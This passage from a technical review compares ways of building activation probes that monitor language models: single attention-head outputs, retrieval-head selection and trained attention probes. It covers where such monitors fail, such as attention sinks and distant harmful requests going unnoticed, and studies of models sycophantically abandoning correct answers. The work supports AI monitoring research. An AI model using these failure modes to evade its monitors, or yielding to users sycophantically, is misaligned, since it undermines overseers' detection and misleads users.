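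The choice of token also decides how much data the researcher has to store. The 1,024 head outputs at one token contain 131,072 numbers, or about 0.26 megabytes at two bytes each. The figures below are for one text, in a model of this size:

| What to store | One token | 3,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 head outputs | 0.26 MB | 0.79 GB | 262 GB |
| 48 chosen head outputs | 0.01 MB | 0.04 GB | 12 GB |
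| Residual stream at one layer | 0.01 MB | 0.02 GB | 8 GB |

Storing activations from only the last token of 1,000 texts takes 0.26 gigabytes, however long the texts are. Storing them from every position would take 262 terabytes if each text were a million tokens long. An attention probe needs the activations from all positions during training, although usually from only one layer. Kramár and colleagues report that their long-text activations for attention probes did not fit into their processors' memory, and that training on long texts took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. A head-output probe avoids most of these demands because the model has already combined the positions. The model still has to process each training text in full, but only once.

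### Why one head might be enough for a long text

A head's output at the last token is a selective summary of the whole text. Its 128 numbers can come mostly from one relevant passage, even one 100,000 tokens back. The residual stream at the same token also contains this contribution, but added to those of all the other heads and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), much of which concerns the next word. With a few hundred labelled examples, it should be easier to fit a probe on 128 numbers from a head that attends to the relevant passage than on the residual stream's 4,096. Some heads seem to specialise in this kind of search. *DySCO* (2026) describes retrieval heads, fewer than 5% of the total, that copy tokens from earlier in the text.

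The weakness of this argument is that the heads learned what to select by predicting text, so all 1,024 may fail to attend to a malware request hidden in a repository when the user asks about something else.

Appending a question about malware reduces this problem by making the hidden request relevant to the next word. But one could then read the model's answer instead, so the probe is useful only if the head outputs are more reliable than the answer. They were more reliable in the experiments on truthfulness. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat whether statements and answers were correct, it was right 64.8% of the time on average, while their head-output probes reached 69% to 70%.

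### Comparisons with the residual stream

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between single heads and the residual stream. They trained probes on 4, 8 and 12 datasets and tested them on kinds of task absent from training. The head-output probes were at least 3 percentage points more accurate than the residual-stream probes each time. The comparison somewhat favoured the heads. The researchers tuned how many heads to use, up to 40 per dataset, but always used one layer of the residual stream per dataset, so some of the difference may come from the extra tuning.

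The choice of training data strongly affected how well the probes worked on other datasets. When Liu and colleagues trained a head-output probe only on TruthfulQA, it was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA examples but 54.4% accurate on the eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised the latter figure to 69.2%, or 70.5% with a simpler probe whose weights are the difference between the average true example and the average false one. As few as ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The high accuracy that Li and colleagues found therefore probably depended heavily on features particular to TruthfulQA.

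*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) found a larger gap with a method that trains no classifier. The method measures the distance between two sets of activation vectors and uses it to detect answers that the supplied documents don't support. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, distances computed for each head gave an AUROC more than 0.2 higher than distances computed for whole layers in Llama-2-7B, and 0.1 higher in Mistral-7B. The advantage was smaller on the other datasets. The paper suggests that combining the heads of a layer dilutes the signal, which fits the argument for reading heads separately. But trained probes may gain less from separating the heads, because they can learn to ignore the irrelevant numbers in a vector, while a distance treats all the numbers alike.

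In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) compared probes for harmful requests trained on the residual stream with probes trained on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. They trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 types of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, with ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per probe. On held-out prompts of the same kind, the average accuracy was 0.90 for the attention output and 0.89 for the residual stream. They then used the highest of the 55 probabilities as a general harmfulness score for 100 harmful prompts from another benchmark and 100 school maths problems. The accuracy was 0.65 for the attention output and 0.60 for the residual stream.

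Both results are poor for a task as easy as telling harmful requests from maths problems. The residual-stream probes got most of the maths problems right but missed most of the harmful prompts, so a lower threshold might have reduced the gap. Comparing AUROCs on the shifted data would have shown whether the threshold contributed to it. The advantage of probing single heads can't explain the difference, because these probes didn't treat the heads separately.

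### Sycophancy and steering

Genadi and colleagues studied dialogues in which a model answers a question correctly and the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model then switched to a wrong answer from those in which it kept its correct one. In Gemma-3-4B, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe 97.3%. Of the attention-head probes, only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers did well.

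The heads had no advantage over the residual stream for detection, but the residual stream's 99.6% accuracy left almost no room for improvement. Accuracies this high also suggest that the task was easy. In the paper's example, the sycophantic reply begins with an apology and the other doesn't, so a probe that reads the reply may partly be detecting apologies.

The heads did much better when the researchers used the probes to change the model's behaviour. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. Genadi and colleagues used the probes' weight vectors, pointed away from sycophancy, and measured how often an initially correct answer became wrong after the challenge:

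| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Gemma's rate fell from 35 of 86 initially correct answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Llama's fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is too large a drop to be chance. However, adding a random vector to the heads also lowered Llama's rate by nine points, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the heads with any vector.

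Li and colleagues had already used steering to make models more truthful, and their results show that the best direction for classifying can differ from the best one for steering. Without steering, LLaMA-7B's answers were both true and informative 30.5% of the time. Adding the probes' weight vectors to the best heads raised this to 34.8%, while adding the difference between those heads' average outputs for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%. Steering all the heads instead of only the best ones raised the rate only to 35.4%. With Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the full method raised the rate from 32.5% to 65.1%.

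These experiments are good evidence that some of the chosen heads affect what the model writes, but weak evidence about where a probe should read. A residual-stream vector affects everything in the later layers, so steering it may do more damage than steering a few heads, even if it carries the clearer signal. In Gemma, the most accurate probe read the residual stream, but steering the residual stream gave almost no benefit.

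The best heads also differ between labels that sound related. Genadi and colleagues compared their 32 best heads for sycophancy with the 32 best for truthfulness and found that only about a third were in both sets. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma's answers more accurate but barely changed how often it abandoned a correct answer. A researcher who wants to detect something new therefore has to search all the heads again.

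### The missing tests on long inputs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts:

| Study | Activations | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Single heads | A question and a short answer |
| Genadi and colleagues | Single heads | A question, two answers and a one-line challenge |
| Shah and colleagues | Whole-layer attention output | Prompts of a few sentences |
| Liu and colleagues | Single heads | Mostly a few sentences; at most, a news article and its summary |
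| Chi and colleagues | Single heads | School essays of up to several hundred words |
| He and colleagues | Whole-layer attention output | Conversations averaging about 3,000 tokens |

The news articles come closest to testing single heads on long text. The probe had to judge whether a summary was faithful to the article before it. Without any training on summaries, the logistic-regression probe from Liu and colleagues was 80.7% accurate on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 64.0% accurate on XSum, a dataset with one-sentence summaries. Training on the same datasets raised these figures to 95.9% and 90.2%. But GPT-4 wrote all the false summaries, while the true ones came from the original datasets, so the probes trained on these datasets may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style, which requires no information from the article.

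He and colleagues tested probes on longer inputs, comparing attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Each probe read one of these from all layers at once. They scored the probes with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because a deployed probe has to work in that range. On conversations about biology, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.4 in Gemma-2-9B and 3.0 in Qwen3-8B. On chemistry, MLP outputs were best in all three models, beating the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points and attention outputs by up to 9.8.

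This is fair evidence against relying on the residual stream by default, but it doesn't support the claim that attention outputs are better because they select from the whole text. MLP outputs were often the better choice, even though an MLP processes each token separately. The difference may instead come from how easily a probe can learn from each kind of activation. Subtracting one layer's residual stream from the next gives the sum of that layer's attention and MLP outputs, so a probe that reads the residual stream at every layer has access to much of the same information in a less convenient form. The average length is also misleading for chemistry, where many of the harmless examples were exam questions far shorter than 3,000 tokens. Because these probes combine scores from many tokens, the results are weak evidence of what a head's output at a single token contains.

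Very few published studies appear to test single-head probes on inputs of thousands of tokens, and possibly none do so at hundreds of thousands. Researchers have tested other kinds of probe at these lengths. Lu and colleagues probed long inputs layer by layer, using the residual stream at the last token. The million-token tests on Gemini used attention probes and other ways of pooling scores. The case for head-output probes on long texts therefore rests on how attention works and on modest gains with short texts.

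The search procedure could also fail on long texts. Many heads may perform equally well on short texts, where a small margin is enough, so the head with the best validation accuracy on short texts may lack the wider margin that long texts require.

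## Choosing heads that carry information from far back in the text

Finding retrieval heads, which fetch relevant content from far back in the input, and training probes only on those is one way to avoid picking heads that work only on short texts. Testing fewer heads also makes it less likely that a useless one will score well by luck. On 100 validation examples, the best of 20 useless heads would be expected to score about 59%, compared with 66% for the best of 1,024.

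Methods for finding retrieval heads apply to the model's own heads, so they can help with head-output probes but not with attention probes. Most serve other purposes, such as saving memory or ranking documents. Some score a head by its attention weights, which show which tokens it reads from, and others by its output, which shows what it passes on. The two kinds of score can differ because heads with identical attention weights can have different value and output matrices.

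### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the first of these scores. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that the sentence answers. As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the input token with its highest attention weight lies in the needle and is the same as the token being written. With k for the needle's tokens and g_h for the tokens that head h copies, the score is

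retrieval score of h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's result on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while switching off random heads lowered the results much less.

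Fine-tuning changed the scores little. A base model's scores had correlations above 0.8 with those of its later versions, including chat models and models with longer context limits. A list of retrieval heads should therefore still apply after most fine-tuning, but a different model family requires a new search.

### Attention from the question to the passage

The copying rule misses heads that help a model answer in words other than the passage's own. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the rule and measured how much attention the question gives to the relevant passages. Let Q be the question's tokens, R the tokens of the relevant passages, and A_h(i, j) the weight that head h gives to token j when the current token is i. Then

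QRscore of h = (1 / |Q|) Σ_{i in Q} Σ_{j in R} A_h(i, j)

A head's score is the average share of attention that the question's tokens give to the relevant passage. If a question has two tokens that give the passage 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention, the head scores 0.2. Computing the score requires knowing which passage is relevant, but not the answer to the question. Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over just 70 examples and called the top heads QRHeads. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 were also among the 32 heads with the highest copying scores. Removing the 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Removing the 32 best copying heads did much less harm, even though the copying score is calculated from that same test.

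They then ranked passages by the attention they received from 16 QRHeads, in inputs of 90,000 to 120,000 tokens. One dataset, LongMemEval, has questions about long chat histories, and the other, CLIPPER, has claims to check against whole books. Giving Llama-3.1-8B only the top-ranked passages instead of the full input improved its results by more than 10% on both. The choice of heads mattered a great deal for finding the relevant passages in LongMemEval:

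| Heads used for ranking (Llama-3.1-8B) | Relevant passages found |
|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8% |
| All heads | 73.2% |
| 16 best copying heads | 81.5% |
| 16 QRHeads chosen on the needle test | 83.4% |
| 16 QRHeads chosen on LongMemEval | 85.6% |

The new score and the more natural data each added about two points. *MuDAF* (2025) also found that the data used to choose heads matters. Removing heads chosen on multi-document questions hurt a model's results on a set of long-text tasks more than removing heads chosen on the needle test did.

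Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the search for heads needs very long texts. Heads chosen on 32,000-token inputs found 85.2% of the relevant passages in LongMemEval at 128,000 tokens, almost as many as heads chosen at the full length. On two other datasets combined, they scored 63.9, compared with 67.2 for heads chosen at the full length. These results suggest that researchers without the compute to search at full length can use shorter texts, but 32,000 tokens is still far longer than the texts in most head-output probe experiments.

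A head could also score well because it attends more to certain positions, such as the start of the input. *Expert Heads* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by giving models two relevant and eight irrelevant documents in nine different orders. A head succeeds on an input if it gives both relevant documents more attention per token than any irrelevant one. An expert head must succeed on more than 60% of questions in every order, and must also rank in the top tenth for attention to the relevant documents.

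Five expert heads in Llama-3-8B then voted on which two documents were relevant. On HotpotQA, 90.7% of their picks were correct, compared with 75.2% for the best separate retrieval model and 66.3% when Llama ranked the documents in its written output. The heads also beat the best retrieval model on MuSiQue (83.6% to 70.3%) but were about equal to it on 2WikiMultiHopQA (77.3% to 77.1%). Inputs had at most 8,192 tokens, so these results are more about choosing among many documents than about handling very long texts. The experiments also didn't remove the expert heads, so they don't show how much the model relies on them.

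### What a head writes towards the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by their output. As its last step, a language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual-stream vector with a fixed vector for that token. Let d_y be the fixed vector for the correct answer token y. In the notation used earlier for a head, the amount that input token j adds to the answer's score through the head is roughly

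φ_j = α_j (d_y · W_O v_j)

The method compares the needle's contribution with that of the rest of the text:

1. Compute φ_j for every input token at the moment the model writes a correct answer token.
2. Add up φ_j over the r tokens of the needle. Call the sum Φ⁺.
3. Add up φ_j over the other n − r tokens and multiply by r / (n − r). The result, Φ⁻, is what an average stretch of r other tokens contributes.
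4. Average Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over all the answer tokens and tests.

In an example from the paper, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the difference is about 4.5. Without step 3, the head would seem to draw most of its support for the answer from irrelevant text.

Suppose a long text includes the sentence "Yuki's flat overlooks the Eiffel Tower", and the question is "Who lives in Paris?" The sentence and the question have no words in common. Two heads attend to "Tower" as the model writes "Yuki" (the weights and contributions follow another of the paper's illustrations):

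| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on "Tower" | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| d_y · W_O v_j at "Tower" | 0 | 16.25 |
| Contribution to the score of "Yuki" | 0 | 1.3 |
| Copying score | 0 | 0 |

Both heads get a copying score of zero because neither has its highest attention weight on the token "Yuki". A score that only measures attention to the sentence would choose head A. Logit-Contribution Scoring chooses head B, the one that supports the answer. Head B can support it by attending to the token "Tower" because "Yuki" comes earlier in the sentence, so previous layers may already have moved the name into the vector at "Tower".

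Gema and colleagues measured heads' copying scores on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test whose questions avoid the needle's wording. The highest score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on the ordinary needle test.

### Tests that remove the chosen heads

To check whether the model depends on the heads, Gema and colleagues used ablation, which removes or replaces part of a model to see what changes. They replaced each chosen head's query with a fixed average, so the question could no longer direct its attention. They then measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, on 800 NoLiMa tests that they hadn't used to choose the heads. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads:

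| 50 heads removed, chosen by | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None removed | 0.401 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |
| The same contrast, with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Copying score on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Removing between 5 and 50 random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402.

The strongest earlier method, at 0.292, did far less damage than Logit-Contribution Scoring. The attention-only version accounts for about half of that gap, so a large part of the improvement comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text rather than from measuring the output. Measuring the output helped a lot in Qwen3-32B, where ROUGE-L fell to 0.077 with that measurement and to 0.346 without it. It made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and in Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version did more damage when the researchers removed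 20 or more heads.

Removing heads that push towards the correct answer might lower accuracy even if they retrieve nothing. Gema and colleagues therefore also removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which support the answer mainly from outside the needle, and ROUGE-L changed little. Removing the top heads left the models' ability to recall well-known facts and do simple arithmetic almost unchanged, so these heads seem to specialise in retrieval.

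Removing the heads also lowered accuracy on tasks that were not used to choose them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the answer requires facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. Removing 50 random heads changed either result by at most 0.05. Across six models and both tasks, removing the heads chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring reduced accuracy the most in 6 of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing the copying heads reduced accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo, perhaps because these questions also need literal copying.

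Logit-Contribution Scoring has two limitations for probing. It finds heads that matter as a group, which may not be the best ones individually. When the researchers tested Qwen3-8B's heads one at a time, by copying each head's activation into a run without the needle, only two of the ten most influential heads were also in the method's top ten. The method also selects mostly late heads in the Qwen models, in layers 29 to 34 of 36 for Qwen3-8B. A score based on the next token may favour late heads because they are closer to the model's output, but the information a probe needs could be clearer in the middle layers.

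The NoLiMa texts were also short, at 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that models could find a nearby passage from a description 95% of the time, but only 0% to 16% of the time at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. This was true even of a 70-billion-parameter model. Distant passages were much easier to find when they shared a distinctive word with the question. This is a problem for appending a question such as "Does this text ask for malware?" before reading a head. A request to "encrypt every file on the victim's laptop" shares no distinctive word with that question, so the heads that would normally retrieve the request may fail to do so at long range.

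### Attention ratios as inputs to a classifier

Attention weights can also feed a classifier directly. An early example is Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, who wanted to detect statements in a model's summaries and answers that the supplied text doesn't support. They expected a model to attend less to the source when it makes something up. For each head, they calculated the average weight per token on the supplied text, A_context, and on the tokens the model had already written, A_new:

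lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

Lookback Lens is a logistic regression trained on the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with each head's ratio averaged over a stretch of the answer. Because its inputs are these ratios, it is neither a head-output probe nor an attention probe. The table compares its AUROC with that of a residual-stream probe at layer 28. Both were trained on question answering, and the new task was summarising news articles.

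| Test | Lookback ratios | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Spans with known boundaries, same task | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Spans with known boundaries, new task | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Eight-token windows, new task | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The ratios lost less accuracy on the new task, but neither method worked well there in the more realistic setting of eight-token windows. When Chuang and colleagues trained on summaries and tested on questions instead, the residual stream did slightly better on spans with known boundaries, scoring 0.85 against the ratios' 0.82. They also transferred the classifier from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one, using a linear map between the two sets of heads. Its AUROC on summaries was 0.74, against 0.84 for a classifier trained on the larger model. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models for misbehaviour,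 still uses these ratios.

The lookback ratio depends on length. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a 1,000-token source and 0.2 to 50 tokens of its own answer. Its average attention per token is 0.0008 for the source and 0.004 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.17. If the source were 10,000 tokens long and the attention were split the same way, the ratio would be 0.02. A classifier trained on short sources could therefore wrongly flag answers based on long sources as invented.

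Attention weights also leave out the content that a head moves. A head might attend equally to "the board approved the merger" and "the board rejected the merger", and its lookback ratio would then be the same for both. This matters little when detecting whether the model attended to its source, but it is a serious limitation when the label depends on what a passage means, as with harmful requests. A head-output probe has a clear advantage in those cases because its input includes the values.

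### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to one even when the text contains no information for it to retrieve. In that case, most heads put their weight on an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives attention regardless of the text's content.

Oskin measured the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found that about 60% of it went to sinks, under a broad definition that includes the first 64 tokens of each passage and all line breaks. The median head was effectively off, with at least 90% of its attention on sinks, at 3.8% of tokens, but a quarter of the heads were off at more than 22.6% of tokens.

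An attention sink can make a head-output probe useless on some texts. Many models put the same marker at the start of every input, and later tokens can't affect it, so its value vector is always the same. If a head gives this marker 95% of its attention, then 95% of the weight in the average that forms z_h falls on a vector that is identical for every text. The probe will give harmful and harmless inputs nearly the same score, and the score will look normal. Recording the sink's share of the attention alongside the score would show when the head's output contained little information about the text.

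Retrieval heads can fail in this way too. Wu and colleagues found that when models invented an answer in the needle test, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a different failure in Llama-3.2-3B, which had to answer questions from one relevant document among 20. The head that attended most to the relevant document gave it 29% of its attention when the model answered correctly and 11% when the model answered incorrectly. The sink's share barely changed, but the share going to irrelevant documents rose from 44% to 61%. Checking only attention to the sink would therefore miss cases where a head attends to the wrong passage.

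Zhu and colleagues also changed the attention directly. Increasing the weight on the relevant document in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 92%. Reducing it lowered accuracy to 32%, close to the model's 28% accuracy without the relevant document. This is good evidence that the model relies on these heads, although the intervention requires knowing which document is relevant.

### Heads that depend on the question

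A head's average score can mislead because the head may attend strongly to the relevant passage in some texts and barely at all in others. Suppose one head gives the passage 0.10 of its attention in every text, while another gives it 0.82 in a tenth of texts and 0.02 in the rest. Both average 0.10, but the second head could be excellent for the texts that activate it and nearly useless for the rest.

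Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, measured how many heads carry information from far back in the text. They called a head local at a given token if most of its attention fell on the first 16 tokens and the most recent 112. They then restricted local heads to those tokens and checked whether the model did worse on long-text tasks. They could restrict up to 60% of heads without a loss when they restricted the same heads at every token, and up to 90% when they chose the local heads separately for each token. Many heads therefore attend to distant text only at some tokens.

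When Donhauser and colleagues kept a long context but replaced the question with a request to describe language models in a few sentences, almost all the heads after the first layer became local. This supports the earlier worry that heads may not attend to a hidden malware request when the user asks about something else, even if their retrieval scores are high.

The active heads also change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B copy random identifiers from long texts. About 13 heads were copying at any one step, but 238 of the 1,024 copied at least once. Removing the heads active at each step hurt performance far more than removing the same number of heads with the highest average scores. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose the active heads after seeing which ones had copied from the identifier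 at that step.

A fairer test used a small network to predict the best five heads at each step and gave the model only the passages those heads attended to. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions correctly this way, compared with 39.8% with five fixed heads. Llama-3.2-3B did better with the fixed heads (42.8% compared with 38.4%), and for the other three models the two methods differed by less than two points. A fixed shortlist therefore seems to lose little accuracy on this task.

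Even a head that always retrieves can attend to a few tokens or to thousands. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a retrieval head that gave 97% of its attention to two tokens in a needle test. When the current token was "Galápagos", the same head spread its attention over many related words, and 90% of it covered about 8,000 tokens. z_h is therefore a weighted average almost entirely of two value vectors in the first case and of thousands in the second, where the information from any one passage is diluted.

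The best heads also depend on when the probe reads. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that the leading heads change between when a model reads its input and when it writes. Wu, Qu and colleagues chose five expert heads in Llama-3-8B by attention from the question and five by attention from the answer, and only two heads were in both groups. The copying score and Logit-Contribution Scoring measure heads while the model writes its answer. QRscore uses the question's tokens, so it is probably a better guide for a probe that reads before the model answers.

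### A good retrieval head may be a poor input for a probe

All of these methods find heads that retrieve information, which is only part of what a probe needs. Logit-Contribution Scoring measures one direction in a head's output, but the probe's label may depend on a different direction. In the Eiffel Tower example, the method rejects head A because that head adds nothing to the score of "Yuki". But 30% of the weight in head A's output comes from the value vector at "Tower", so a probe for whether a text mentions a landmark might do better with head A.

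Finding a relevant passage is also easier than judging a claim against it. On CLIPPER, heads in Llama-3.2-3B found 94.6% of the relevant chapters, and heads in Llama-3.1-70B found 98.2%. When each model then used the chapters its heads had selected to check claims about the books, the smaller model got 24.4% right and the larger one 74.1%. The smaller model's activations may not have contained a usable judgement of the claims, so a probe trained to predict whether a claim is true could fail even when the heads find the right text.

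A head that focuses its attention on one sentence is also a poor fit for labels whose evidence is spread across the text, such as whether a conversation gradually turns towards a cyberattack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether their heads help with tasks such as summarising long documents, which also require information from the whole text.

None of these retrieval-head studies appears to have trained a probe for a document-level label on the outputs of the heads it found. Until someone does, it is best to use retrieval scores to make a shortlist, then choose from it by probe accuracy on long validation texts. The shortlist should probably include heads from more than one method, and a few high-scoring heads from an ordinary probe search, in case the label depends on something other than retrieval.

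## Training an added attention layer to combine tokens

An attention probe learns how to weight the tokens, so researchers don't need to search the model for a good head. It learns this weighting entirely from its training set, which may contain only a few hundred short texts.

### The formula

An attention probe can have one head or several. These heads belong to the probe and are separate from the model's own attention heads. Each has two trained vectors, a query u_h and a value vector w_h. For a text with residual-stream vectors x_1 to x_n, head h computes

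s_hj = u_h · x_j + c_h j

β_hj = exp(s_hj) / Σ_m exp(s_hm)

A_h = Σ_j β_hj (w_h · x_j)

and the probe adds up the heads:

p = σ(Σ_h A_h + b)

The term c_h j is an optional position bias, a trained number multiplied by the token's position. In pseudocode:

```
for each head h:
    for each token j:
        score[j] = dot(u[h], x[j]) + c[h] * j
        value[j] = dot(w[h], x[j])
    weight = softmax(score)
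    output[h] = sum over j of weight[j] * value[j]
p = sigmoid(sum over h of output[h] + b)
```

Suppose we apply a probe with one head and no position bias to the text "please wipe their server". Let each token's vector have two numbers, and let u = (1, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = −1. All the values in this example are invented.

| Token | x_j | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
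| please | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.032 | −2 | −0.06 |
| wipe | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.644 | 3 | 1.93 |
| their | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.087 | −1 | −0.09 |
| server | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.237 | 2 | 0.47 |

The last column adds up to 2.25. Adding b gives 1.25, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.78.

The query vector determines how much attention each token gets, and the value vector determines the token's value, so a token with a high value can still have little effect on the probe's output. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* gives an example from a prompt about a jammer. The word "jammer" had the highest value, but "research" and "purposes" got the most attention and had low values, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

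A head's output is a weighted average of the token values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. Ten suspicious sentences therefore don't produce a higher score than one equally suspicious sentence that already has nearly all the weight.

### Mean and last-token probes as special cases

If the query is zero and there is no position bias, every token gets the same weight and the attention probe becomes a mean probe. In the example, the four values average 0.5, and the probability is 0.38.

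A large positive position bias c turns the attention probe into a last-token probe. With c = 5, the four scores become 5, 13, 16 and 22, and "server" gets 99.7% of the weight. As c grows, the output approaches the value of "server", which is 2, and the probability approaches 0.73. A large negative c puts nearly all the weight on the first token instead.

An attention probe with a position bias can therefore match either simple probe, and with perfect optimisation it would fit the training texts at least as well. It may still do worse on new texts, either because it overfits or because the optimiser stops before finding the best weights.

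### Where the attention probe came from

Researchers often credit the one-head version to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), where it played a minor part. The paper examines sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Earlier work had reported that probes on these features slightly outperformed ordinary probes when both pooled over all the tokens.

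Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 60 datasets, with prompts between 5 and 1,024 tokens long. Max-pooled feature probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When they added attention probes to the ordinary methods and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions for both the feature probes and the ordinary methods, the feature probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Much of the feature probes' apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens.

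### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues used attention probes to flag "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm. For example, a complaint about dangerous negligence on a construction site is high-stakes, unlike an argument about where to have dinner. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor".

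The researchers tested the probes on 6,461 texts from six datasets from other sources, including chats with an assistant, medical notes and records of tool use. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, so the probes may partly have learned to predict which texts GPT-4o would label high-stakes, although the researchers' own labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o's.

The comparison covered six ways of pooling, with three training runs each:

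- the mean of the token scores
- the maximum
- the last token's score
- the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens
- a softmax probe
- a one-head attention probe without a position bias

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best and differed little. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The two methods based on a maximum came close to the best probes only on a dataset of doctor-patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues chose the attention probe for their other experiments because it had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95. However, the softmax probe did slightly better on the test data.

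The softmax probe has only one trained vector, θ. It gives each token the value θ · x_j and weights the tokens by the softmax of θ · x_j / 5, so it is an attention probe whose query must equal its value vector w divided by 5. Its slightly better test results suggest that a separate query adds little on this task. The mean probe was probably competitive because the stakes of a conversation usually depend on most of its content. It was also the best of the three when training examples were scarce.

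At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. The probe required far less computation. By the paper's count, an attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, twice as many as a mean probe, while Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion.

No text in these tests was longer than 4,000 tokens. Even in a much shorter text, other content could lower the attention probe's score for a harmful request, as happened when a request for ways to harass people in the street came after a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

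### Adding more heads

EleutherAI researchers Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added multiple heads and the position bias. They trained probes on three layers of each of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, using two collections of datasets. One collection, from the earlier MOSAIC project, had 11 datasets, including tweets, bank customers' questions, news items, short biographies and computer code. The other came from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

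They used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, and used five-fold cross-validation to choose the weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the trained values. They trained the attention probes for 500 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks. They trained the mean and last-token probes for 2,000 steps with LBFGS, which suits small, smooth problems such as logistic regression.

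On the MOSAIC datasets, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. Attention probes with one head did better than mean probes on some datasets and worse on others, while those with eight heads did better on most. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight.

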